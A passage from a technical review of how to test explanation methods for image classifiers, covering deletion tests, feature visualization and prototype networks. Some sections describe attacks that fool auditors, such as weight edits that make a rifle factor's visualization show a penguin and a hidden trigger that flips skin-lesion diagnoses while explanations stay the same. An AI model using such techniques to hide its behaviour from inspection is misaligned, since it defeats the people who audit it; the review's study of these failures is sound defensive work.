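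They also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings for the flawed model.

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
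| Scores for human-defined concepts | 3 | 2 |

The maps made people less confident in the flawed model but did not lead them to reject it. Only the people who saw concept scores and received the warning rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals, based on a measure that can compare all types of explanation.

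For a learned factor, a sensible first step is to include images that contain whatever the factor might be using, since a map cannot highlight reeds in a photograph without any. To check for false alarms, researchers can paste a conspicuous object, such as a text label, into a corner of several photographs and keep those where the factor's value before any ReLU or sigmoid stays the same. If the map still highlights the label, the method is responding to conspicuous objects, which is grounds for discarding the map. Repeating the check with a few different objects guards against an object whose opposite effects on the factor happen to cancel.

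### Scoring a map by deleting pixels

Another common test removes pixels in order of their scores and records how quickly the output falls. A steep fall suggests that the high-scoring pixels are important to the output. The insertion version starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so the output should rise quickly if the map is good.

As with occlusion, the output may fall either because the important evidence is gone or because an image full of grey or black pixels is unlike anything in the training data. The second effect probably distorted the earlier test on artificial shapes, which used black patches.

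*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the two explanations. ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every image with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. The procedure takes a lot of compute, since it trains five networks for every method and every amount of deletion. If several regions contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

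Retraining also introduces problems. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a retrained network can reach depends on how much information about the class the altered images still contain. If a map covers a bird exactly, the grey patch is bird-shaped, and a new network can learn from its outline. ROAR may also favor smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that blurring alone raised one method's ROAR score to about the level of Grad-CAM. In the same experiment, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, deleting up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients did not reduce accuracy.

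Some alternatives need less retraining. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes Eval-X, which trains a single substitute network on images with about half of their pixels masked at random. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) questions whether retraining is always necessary. A vision transformer, for example, can omit the tokens for deleted patches, so no fill colour is needed.

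ROAR is especially unsuitable for a learned factor. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR evaluates retrained models instead of the model someone wants to explain. After retraining, factor 17 may respond to something else or have no counterpart. Training a substitute network to predict the original factor's activation from masked images could also mislead. If reeds and white wing patches always appear together, the substitute could predict the activation from the reeds even if the original encoder uses only the wing patch.

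It is better to keep the encoder fixed and look for results that do not depend on how the pixels were removed. The test deletes the highest-scoring regions step by step and records the activation, using at least two fills, such as a blurred copy and the average colour. Two controls delete regions of the same size and shape, one at random positions with about 20 random seeds, and the other in the order given by the map for a random direction. The factor's own map is worth keeping only if deleting regions in its order lowers the activation faster than both controls with every fill. If it succeeds with only one fill, the factor may be reacting to the fill, and a more realistic edit is needed to check.

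## Images optimised to activate a factor

Attribution maps and deletion tests start from an existing photograph. An optimised image, or feature visualization, is instead built by searching for pixel values that make a factor as active as possible, so it is not limited to what the dataset contains. For factor 17, it could show reeds without a bird, even if every photograph of reeds in the dataset includes one. But it can also show patterns that never appear in the images the model is used on, which causes most of the method's problems.

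### The search and its constraints

The technique, called activation maximisation, looks for the image

x* = argmax [c(x) − λR(x)]

where c(x) is the factor's activation, R(x) is a penalty for unwanted properties, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual method is gradient ascent:

1. Start from faint random noise around mid-grey.
2. Run the image through the encoder and compute the gradient of c(x) − λR(x) with respect to every pixel.
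3. Move each pixel a small step ε along its gradient: x ← x + ε∇(c(x) − λR(x)).
4. Repeat several hundred or a few thousand times.

The search finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest, so different starting points can give different images. Sparse factors are usually inactive on noise, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow after the final ReLU. It should therefore maximise the value before the ReLU, which is also the value used for gradient maps.

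Without a penalty, the result usually looks like coloured static, because tiny contributions from many pixel values can add up to a large activation. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a bird's head adds 10 to a factor's activation, and each pixel value also has a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, in an irregular pattern. On a photograph, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. But the optimiser can raise every value with a positive weight from 0.5 to 1 and lower every other value to 0, which adds 150,528 × 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 75, far more than the head does. The resulting static meets the optimiser's objective, but it doesn't help explain how the factor responds to photographs.

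A frequency penalty discourages static in the optimised image. The most common one, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1. Another option is to describe the image as a sum of waves, scaled to favour coarse patterns, and optimise the waves instead of the pixels. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) describes this conversion as invertible. It therefore rules out no images and only changes which peak the search is likely to reach.

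Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each optimisation step. Static that depends on the exact position of each pixel then no longer activates the factor, but a shape such as a head still does. For one network, Bareeva and colleagues rotated the image by up to 20 degrees and scaled it by between 0.75 and 1.025. The drawback is that the image may no longer show that a factor depends on an exact angle or size.

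A generative prior is a stronger constraint. The search runs over the inputs of an image generator, so every candidate resembles the generator's training images. Nguyen and colleagues used this method in 2016 to visualise the units of a network.

A single optimised image shows only one way to activate the factor. To find others, the program can optimise several images together with a diversity term, maximising their total activation minus μ times their similarity. Suppose reeds activate a polysemantic factor at 8 and car grilles at 5. Two pictures of reeds, with a similarity of 1, score 16 − μ, and one picture of each, with a similarity of 0, scores 13. The grille appears only if μ is greater than 3. If μ is too large, the images may differ in ways unrelated to the factor.

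All these constraints make the image easier to interpret by adding assumptions that do not come from the factor. If an optimised image shows a smooth, well-formed bird, its smoothness and shape may come partly from the constraints.

### FLINT and the trouble with large photographs

*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) introduced FLINT, which trains an ordinary classifier together with a concept-based one. The second model computes unlabelled factors from the first one's hidden layers and predicts the class with a linear head. To show what a factor responds to, FLINT takes the three training images of a class that activate it most, dims each to 30% or 40% of its brightness, and maximises

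λ₁ × activation − λ₂ × total variation − λ₃ × penalty for out-of-range pixels

for 300 steps. The weights are 2, 6 and 10 for greyscale images, and 2, 20 and 20 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The dimmed image already contains a faint version of the pattern, which the optimiser can strengthen.

On small images, this revealed details that were unclear from the training images alone. The top images for one CIFAR-10 factor were all white dogs, and the optimised versions emphasised the area around the eyes and nose. Another factor, trained on sketches, mattered for both dogs and lions. The optimiser strengthened similar strokes in both. These strokes formed the dogs' ears and mouths and the lions' manes.

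Twenty people judged written descriptions of ten factors from the sketch model. They agreed with the correct descriptions in 77.5% of responses and rejected deliberately wrong ones in 83.7%. They saw the top training images as well as the optimised ones, so the survey does not isolate the effect of the optimised images. The researchers based the "correct" descriptions on their own reading of the factors, so the result shows that other people could see the same patterns, but not that those patterns determine the factors' activation.

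Parekh and colleagues, who later built VisCoIN, found that the method works poorly on large photographs. It fills the image with repeated patterns that make it hard to recognise anything. In their example, a viewer would struggle to see from FLINT's image that the factor responds to yellow heads.

Pooling is a likely cause of the repetition. If a factor averages its response over a 7 × 7 grid, a pattern in one cell contributes only 1/49 of what it would if it filled all 49. Copying the pattern into every cell therefore increases the factor's activation, and a yellow head becomes a field of yellow texture with no bird around it. In a 32-pixel photograph, the object fills most of the frame, which leaves less room for copies.

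An optimised image can also be muddled because the factor itself has several meanings, even if the optimiser works properly. When FLINT was trained on handwritten digits with only 4 factors instead of 25, each factor covered too many classes and its optimised images mixed too many patterns.

If optimisation starts from a dimmed photograph of a bird, the final image will probably still contain a bird, whatever the factor responds to. Repeating the optimisation from a photograph with low activation, and from plain noise, helps to distinguish what the optimiser added from what was there at the start.

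### A circuit that shows one thing and does another

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether an optimised image has to reflect what a unit does on photographs. They built a counterexample inside Inception-V1, a standard image classifier. It combines an existing unit F that responds to feathers, an existing unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a small classifier E. The classifier outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for images from any stage of the optimisation. Three further units combine these values, using a large constant k. In this example, k is 100, and D and F have the same values in both cases:

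| Unit | Rule | During optimisation (E = 0) | On a photograph (E = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | responds to doughnuts | 7 | 7 |
| F | responds to feathers | 3 | 3 |
| B | max(0, D − kE) | 7 | 0 |
| C | max(0, F + kE − k) | 0 | 3 |
| A | B + C | 7 | 3 |

Unit A has the same activation as the feather unit, F, on photographs and as the doughnut unit, D, during optimisation. Visualising A therefore produces a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the circuit always behaves this way if E perfectly separates photographs from images generated during optimisation and k is at least as large as the activations of D and F. In practice, E correctly classified 99.49% of test images, because an image that starts as noise never comes to look like a photograph.

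Adding such a circuit to every unit in the last layer made each one display another unit's image. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Replacing D with a single filter that contains the Mona Lisa also made a unit display that picture.

Their second method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. They added filters to a layer of a ResNet-50, with a threshold so high that the filters stay inactive on natural images and respond only during optimisation. Optimising an image for any of the layer's 512 units then produced nearly the same result, and validation accuracy did not change.

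Both methods add parts to the network that an inspector could find. They matter mainly because they prove that a unit's optimised image can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. For ordinary factors, the second method also suggests a simple check, comparing the optimised image's activation with the highest activation on any photograph. If these are 50 and 8, the image shows the factor at an activation it never reaches in use. Stopping the search at about 8 keeps the activation realistic, although the image may still be strange.

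### How ordinary networks process these images

Most networks have not been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They chose output units because the class each one should respond to is known. If an optimised image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

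For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images, and put the result on a scale with two reference points:

similarity = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_opt is the correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, s_same that between photographs within a class, and s_diff that between photographs from different classes. If the three correlations are 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the similarity is (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

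Through the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity was around zero, meaning that the activations for an optimised cat image resembled those for real cats no more than the activations for a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

The gap does not arise simply because the optimised images are unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues also tested photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Within each collection, photographs of the same class had activations much more similar to each other than those of optimised images were to those of natural ImageNet images, except in the last few layers.

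They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. I think this is fair for the images they tested, but the evidence covers only one network, one optimisation method and the output units for ten classes. Some mismatch is also harmless, because an optimised image may have odd colours and edges, which affect early layers, and still show the right object. The mismatch in the middle layers, which respond to object parts, is harder to dismiss.

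To adapt the test to a learned factor, one can use the factor's top-activating photographs in place of a class and random photographs in place of other classes. The test should cover only the layers before the factor. For a polysemantic factor, one should first sort the top photographs into groups, then compare the optimised image with each group. Otherwise, the photographs may differ so much that s_same is barely above s_diff, which makes the score unstable.

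### What the extremes of a function reveal

Even a perfect optimiser finds only the two images that activate a factor most and least. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone who knows these two images and their activations can predict the activation on any other image.

In the simplest case, a factor's lowest and highest activations are enough to determine the values in between. Suppose a factor depends only on how yellow the head is, from 0 to 1, and its activation is a linear function of yellowness. If the lowest activation is 0.2 at no yellow and the highest is 0.8 at full yellow, only one line fits both points, so the activation for a half-yellow head must be 0.5.

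It can fail as soon as there are two inputs. Let x₁ be how yellow the head is and x₂ how black the wings are, and consider two factors, adapted from an example in their proof:

- factor P = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)
- factor Q = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

| Bird | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow head, no black on the wings | 1 | 1 |
| No yellow on the head, black wings | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow head, black wings | 0.9 | 0.1 |

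The same images activate factors P and Q most and least. But P responds mainly to the head and Q to the wings, and they differ sharply on a yellow-headed blackbird. More optimisation runs or a diversity term would not reveal this difference, because each factor has only one maximum.

The general theorem covers neural networks, piecewise-linear functions and monotonic functions. Always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest values gives an error of at most half the range. For these functions, no way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee correctly telling whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error might be smaller, but it cannot fall below a quarter of the range. The same reasoning applies to top-activating photographs, since two factors can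 share their top ten images and differ on all the others.

This is a worst-case result, like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on attribution maps, and it does not establish how often trained networks behave this way. People who see optimised images predict activations better than chance, though natural images help them more. Geirhos and colleagues also looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units, people tended to find a unit easier to interpret if the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (correlation −0.36). But the relationship weakened when the researchers included later steps, and a second measure of simplicity showed no relationship, so they treat the finding as preliminary.

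### Gradient slingshots

The attack by Bareeva and colleagues leaves the architecture alone and changes only the weights. It relies on the fact that standard software always starts the search near the same point, faint noise around mid-grey. The attacker chooses a target picture t and retrains the network so that, in a narrow tunnel of images between the starting point and t, the activation becomes

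c(x) = C − (γ/2)‖t − x‖²

The gradient is then γ(t − x), which points at the target. With step size ε, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. If εγ is 0.1, about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. Photographs lie outside the tunnel, so the factor can respond to them as before. The training loss has one term for the shape of the tunnel and another that penalises changes in the network's activations on ordinary images.

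In one experiment, the attack made the optimised image for the "wolf spider" unit of a ResNet-50 show a Dalmatian. Another experiment used a weapon detector deliberately trained to classify assault rifles as harmless, and the attack made the image for its internal rifle factor show a penguin. The table gives values before and after each attack. An AUROC of 1 means the activation perfectly separates the original concept from everything else.

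| | Wolf spider → Dalmatian | Assault rifle → penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 76.1% → 75.1% | – |
| Other weapons recognised | – | 99.3% → 98.0% |
| AUROC for the original concept | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Similarity of optimised image to target | 0.53 → 0.69 | 0.60 → 0.88 |

After the attack, the detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless, but an auditor relying on optimised images would find a penguin factor and no rifle factor. The rifle factor is a direction in the network's feature space, much like a factor from a sparse autoencoder, so there is little reason to expect autoencoder factors to be safer. Retraining took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

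The attack did not always reproduce the target photograph fully. The ResNet-50 image had the Dalmatian's eyes and fur pattern but not the photograph's composition. In tests on CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the smallest network's accuracy by 51 percentage points and the largest network's by only 2, which suggests that it becomes easier as models grow. ProxPulse, another attack that changes only the weights, did worse in Bareeva and colleagues' comparison. It lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 7 to 18 points and barely moved the image towards the target.

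Top-activating photographs revealed both manipulations. About 91 of the rifle factor's top 100 images were the same before and after the attack, and none showed the target species of penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, although a Dalmatian ranked first after the attack. An auditor can see the mismatch between photographs of rifles and an optimised image of a penguin without having the original model. However, other researchers have shown that retraining can also change a unit's top photographs, so this check is not foolproof either.

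Starting the search from a photograph might avoid the tunnel, but when Geirhos and colleagues did this, the silent filters still produced nearly identical images.

### Does a more realistic image explain more?

Two newer methods are designed to produce more natural images. MACO (Fel and colleagues, 2023) describes the image as a sum of waves and fixes the strength of each wave at its average in real photographs, so the optimisation can change only how the waves line up. VITAL (2025) steers the optimisation so that the network's internal features for the image have statistics like those for real images, and it favours features that are relevant to the chosen unit.

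The static, the silent filters and the mismatch in the middle layers all arise because the search leaves the range of images that the network normally handles. Making the optimised images more realistic should reduce these problems by keeping the search closer to that range.

Gradient slingshots can mislead MACO despite its realistic images. Bareeva and colleagues altered a vision transformer so that visualizations of its "broccoli" unit would show sea lions. When they applied MACO to that unit, the images matched "sea lions" better than "broccoli", even though the attack was not designed for MACO. They describe the evidence as preliminary, but it shows that fixing the wave strengths is not enough to recover what the unit responds to.

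A realistic image can also mislead when there is no attacker. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A visualization that showed a lifelike cow in a field would pass their layer-by-layer test, and viewers would take the unit for a cow detector. A generator trained on such photographs would tend to produce this image, because the photographs rarely show an empty field. An unrealistic image filled with green texture would represent the unit more accurately.

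Some methods, such as VITAL, match internal statistics by pushing an image's features towards those of real images. A high score on a test that compares the two sets of features would therefore partly reflect what the method optimised. Faithfulness needs a separate test, for example removing a cow from the optimised image and checking whether the factor's activation falls.

### Using optimised images to form a hypothesis

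Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimised images for exploration but not for confirmation, and always alongside dataset images. They advise against relying on optimised images to audit a model that someone else trained.

Optimised images are useful for exploration because they are not limited to the dataset and can suggest ideas that its photographs might never prompt. Suppose the top photographs for factor 17 all show yellow-headed blackbirds among reeds, but optimising images from several starting points produces pale vertical stripes and no bird. The stripes suggest that the factor responds to reeds, and perhaps to anything with thin upright lines, such as a fence or a barcode.

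If an optimised image shows stripes, one should check that they are not an artefact of the search before concluding that the factor responds to stripes. They should appear with different constraints and starting points, and at activations that real photographs also reach. With a sparse autoencoder, it also helps to count the other active factors. If a typical photograph activates about 95 and the optimised image activates 2,000, the autoencoder is working far outside its normal range.

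If the stripes pass these checks, the next step is to test the factor on photographs that contain stripes but no birds, such as photographs of fences. If the factor stays inactive, the stripes probably either activate it only in artificial images or are only part of what activates it.

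## Training patches shown as the meaning of a prototype

Prototype networks explain a factor with part of a real training photograph, so they don't need to synthesise an image. A prototype is a point in the network's feature space, and its activation measures how close the closest part of a new photograph is to that point. The user sees a patch of the new photograph beside a patch of a training photograph, and the explanation is that the first looks like the second.

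### How ProtoPNet matches a patch

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced for bird and car photographs. It processes a bird photograph as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the 224 × 224-pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a vector z of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. Each prototype p is a vector of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² between the prototype and each of the 49 cells.
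3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
4. The highest of the 49 scores becomes the prototype's activation.
5. A linear head computes the class scores from the activations.

With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2.

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of CUB's 200 species. During training, one loss term pulls at least one cell of every photograph towards a prototype of the correct species, and another pushes the cells away from prototypes of other species. Because the resulting prototypes may not match any photograph exactly, a projection step replaces each one with the nearest cell vector from the training photographs of its species. A final step refits the head.

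After projection, the prototype equals the vector for one cell of one training photograph, so that photograph is also the one that activates it most. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes the patch a faithful visualization, because the network uses that vector to classify new photographs. On cropped bird photographs, accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2% depending on the base network, and was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same network without prototypes.

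The cell's vector is a list of numbers, so the program needs a rule for choosing which pixels to display. ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph, smoothing between cells. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of the values.

### Why the box can mislead

Enlarging a 7 × 7 grid to 224 × 224 pixels turns each cell into a square 32 pixels wide. But the cell's value can depend on a much larger area of the image, called its receptive field. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) report that in most networks used for such models, the average receptive field is the entire image. The smallest average they found was about 70% of the image, for VGG19.

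| Region | Pixels | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| One enlarged cell | 1,024 | 2% |
| Highest 5% of the enlarged map | about 2,500 | 5% |
| Average receptive field, VGG19 | about 35,000 | 70% |
| Average receptive field, most other networks | 50,176 | 100% |

Even with VGG19, the pixels that can affect a cell cover about 34 times the area of the enlarged cell. Enlarging the grid also relies on each cell describing the pixels at the same position in the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues point out that swapping the grid's rows and columns would break this link. A box in the top right corner would move to the bottom left, but every activation and prediction would stay the same because ProtoPNet takes the maximum over all positions.

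Even when a prototype's receptive field is large, its similarity score can depend mostly on a small area of the image. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) blacked out the most important pixels according to an attribution map. For ProtoPNet prototypes with a ResNet-50, deleting less than 2% of the image was enough, on average, to reduce the similarity score by 80%. However, the box drawn to show this area may be in the wrong place.

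### Testing the boxes

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested this on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree uses prototypes as the branching points of a decision tree and enlarges only the best-matching cell. They compared enlargement with SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, a random map, and prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. They scored each map with a deletion test, which removes up to 2% of the pixels and averages the fraction of the similarity score that remains, so a lower score is better.

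| Model, with ResNet-50 | Enlargement | SmoothGrad × input | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped CUB photographs | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| ProtoTree, full CUB photographs | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

On the training photographs that supply the prototypes, ProtoTree's enlarged cells did barely better than random pixels. ProtoPNet did much better, but cropping probably helped, because even a misplaced box is likely to land on a bird that fills the frame.

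The misplaced boxes also made ProtoTree seem to rely on the background. With enlargement, 35.4% of its prototype patches and 51.9% of the patches in test photographs had less than 5% of their area on the bird. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%. PRP's patches are more believable because it also did best in the deletion test. The overlap figures alone are weaker evidence, since a method that simply highlights birds would get a similar result.

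A different test changes only the pixels outside the box. If the box contained all the evidence, the activation would stay the same. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) took the most active prototype in each CUB test photograph and drew a box around the highest 10% of the enlarged map. They then searched for small changes outside the box that would most lower the prototype's activation.

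They also retrained the models to try to fix the problem. One technique covers random rectangles in the training photographs. Another passes each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area masked, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. The table shows the effect of the search before and after retraining, using the best variant for each model.

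| Model | Drop in activation | Drop in accuracy (points) | Drop in activation after retraining | Drop in accuracy after retraining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 8.2 | 1.7% | 2.5 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 4.8 | 8.4% | 3.8 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 12.1 | 1.7% | 4.9 |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 5.8 | 0.1% | 1.9 |

The drops in activation are hard to compare between models because each model converts distances into scores differently. If the squared distance rises from 0.01 to 0.02, ProtoPNet's score falls by 15%, while ProtoTree's, which is e^(−d²), falls by only 1%. This may be why ProtoTree's activations seem fairly stable even though its accuracy falls the most.

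Random masking alone reduced ProtoPNet's drop in activation from 23.7% to 5.0%, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 76.4% to 78.6%. The second technique reduced the drop further but made training take about 40% longer. Neither technique changes the receptive field, so a stronger search might still find pixels outside the patch that affect the activation.

### Tracing the match back to pixels

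*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduced PRP, which leaves the model unchanged and replaces only the enlargement step. PRP assigns the prototype's whole similarity score to the best-matching cell, then divides it among the numbers in that cell's vector, giving more to numbers closer to the prototype's corresponding numbers. Ordinary relevance propagation then carries these amounts back to the pixels.

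Gautam and colleagues tested whether the boxes could help remove an unwanted signal. They pasted a yellow square, like a sticky note, onto every stop sign in the training data. The resulting ProtoPNet recognised all the test stop signs with the square but only 6.5% of those without it. Based on the enlarged maps, two of the ten stop-sign prototypes appeared to be responsible. Removing both reduced accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, but refitting the head raised it again to 88.8%. Accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The other prototypes must also have carried information about the square, although their heatmaps did not clearly show this.

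In a second model, trained with the square on half the stop signs, PRP highlighted the square for all ten prototypes, though more strongly for some than others. This model also recognised 94.6% of the clean signs, so it did not need the square to recognise a stop sign.

PRP is not always better than enlargement. Carmichael and colleagues compared the two with an insertion test that started from a random image, where higher scores are better. PRP scored higher than enlargement on a shortened ResNet-18 (0.95 versus 0.88) but lower on a shortened ResNet-50 (0.34 versus 0.42). It is therefore worth running a deletion or insertion test on a model before relying on its PRP maps.

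### Limiting what a cell can see

Carmichael and colleagues also built PixPNet, which uses fewer layers so that each cell has a smaller receptive field. It displays the exact receptive field of the matching cell instead of an enlarged square. Pixels outside this region cannot affect the match, which is a stronger guarantee than retraining or an attribution map provides.

| Base network | Average receptive field | Accuracy on full CUB photographs |
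|---|---|---|
| VGG13, shortened | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG16 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, shortened | 100% | 81.8% |

On a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, 9.7% of the area is about 70 × 70 pixels, small enough to isolate a bird's head in many photographs. The PixPNet that achieved this was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the best PixPNet. With the smallest receptive field, restoring 13% of the pixels in PixPNet's order recovered the original similarity score, whereas the order given by enlargement required 84%.

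The 75.3% accuracy is similar to the 72.7% to 75.7% that Chen and colleagues report for single ProtoPNets on uncropped photographs. Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's published code used test accuracy to guide training, so the older figures may be slightly too high.

*Keeping Parts Honest*, a paper from November 2026, takes a similar approach with a vision transformer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) divides the object into parts and compares each part, and some pairs of parts, with learned prototypes. The contribution of part k to a class score is

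s × w_k × (cos(f_k, P_k) − 1)

where s is a learned scale, w_k is the share of the object that the part covers, f_k describes the part, and P_k is the class's prototype for it. A perfect match contributes 0 and a worse match lowers the score. If a wing covers 20% of the bird and has a cosine similarity of 0.9, its contribution is −0.02s.

Each part's contribution depends only on the patches credited to that part, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. The model displays each part beside the same part in training photographs of the predicted class. A missing part and a perfect match both contribute 0, so readers need to interpret the number together with the picture.

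The receptive field can also be shown without redesigning the network. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) finds it by brute force and displays it for each prototype. But if the receptive field covers the whole image, the display is accurate but not very informative.

### Patches that match for invisible reasons

Even when the region is right, the user has to guess what the two patches have in common. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether ProtoPNet's similarity scores match people's judgments of which patches are similar. They saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen CUB species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people hardly notice. They left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged and trained three ProtoPNets on the modified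 dataset.

The models were 80% to 82% accurate when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original test photographs. In the researchers' examples, removing the compression also sharply lowered similarity scores, although the patches looked almost the same. A user who saw two matching bird heads would have no reason to suspect that compression was part of the match.

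Compressing half the training photographs at random, regardless of species, mostly solved the problem. Accuracy was then 75% to 78% whether or not the test photographs were compressed, and the similarity scores were more stable. But this solution requires someone to suspect compression first.

In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to make prototypes match a different part of the bird, such as a head prototype matching the stomach, by adding noise too faint for people to see. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They tested the five most active prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. The match moved for at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

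Training on deliberately perturbed photographs reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points. This kind of noise is unlikely to occur by chance, so the compression experiment is more relevant to everyday use.

Changing the photograph's colour, shape or texture and measuring the effect on the similarity score can show which visible property matters. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) uses this method to add explanations to ProtoPNet's prototypes. The method doesn't need an accurate box, but it can only reveal properties that someone thought to change.

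### Bird prototypes made from cars

A model can also classify accurately with prototypes that make no sense to a person. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT, a prototype network based on a vision transformer, to recognise birds in the CUB dataset. They then replaced every prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs and fine-tuned the model.

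| Base network | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

Some of the new matches seem reasonable, such as black wings with black car doors, or a bird's eye with a headlight. Baniecki and Biecek warn that this impression comes from confirmation bias, since people look for a resemblance once the model has put two patches side by side. The same can happen with ordinary bird prototypes, where a plausible resemblance is much easier to find.

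The experiment shows that high accuracy is poor evidence that the displayed patches explain the predictions. It does not show that the original bird patches were meaningless, because the network had already learned to recognise birds and the replacement procedure chose car patches whose vectors were close to the original prototypes.

Anyone with the original training photographs can check for such a substitution by measuring the prototype's distance to their patches. A properly projected prototype should have a distance of zero, apart from rounding errors, to at least one patch. A car prototype in a bird classifier would normally fail this check. The check shows where the prototype came from, but not which of the patch's properties the model uses.

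PIP-Net, another prototype network, has no projection step, so this substitution does not work on it. Baniecki and Biecek instead retrained it on images of skin lesions so that a small pattern in a corner would switch the diagnosis between benign and malignant. The retraining also kept each image's prototype activations similar with and without the pattern, so a user could see nearly the same explanation for two opposite diagnoses. The pattern changed 82% to 91% of diagnoses, depending on the base network, while accuracy on images without it fell by 0.1 to 4.8 percentage points.

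Baniecki and Biecek argue that such an attack would be easier to notice in a concept bottleneck model with named concepts, because the user can compare each name with the image. Users can't make this check with unlabelled prototypes. Comparing the prototypes' contributions for both diagnoses may still help, since the prediction cannot change unless the activations or the head's weights change.

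## Turning a change in a factor into a change in an image

When two patches match, the viewer has to guess which property they share. A decoded edit instead compares two versions of the same image. A researcher changes a factor's activation, passes the result through an image generator or decoder, and looks for what changed in the picture. If raising the factor makes a bird's head yellower and changes nothing else, "yellow head" is a good hypothesis for what the factor represents. But the picture depends on the decoder as well as the factor.

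### Latent traversals

The technique became common with variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latents, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus β times a penalty that limits how much information the latents carry. β is 1 in an ordinary VAE and usually larger in a β-VAE.

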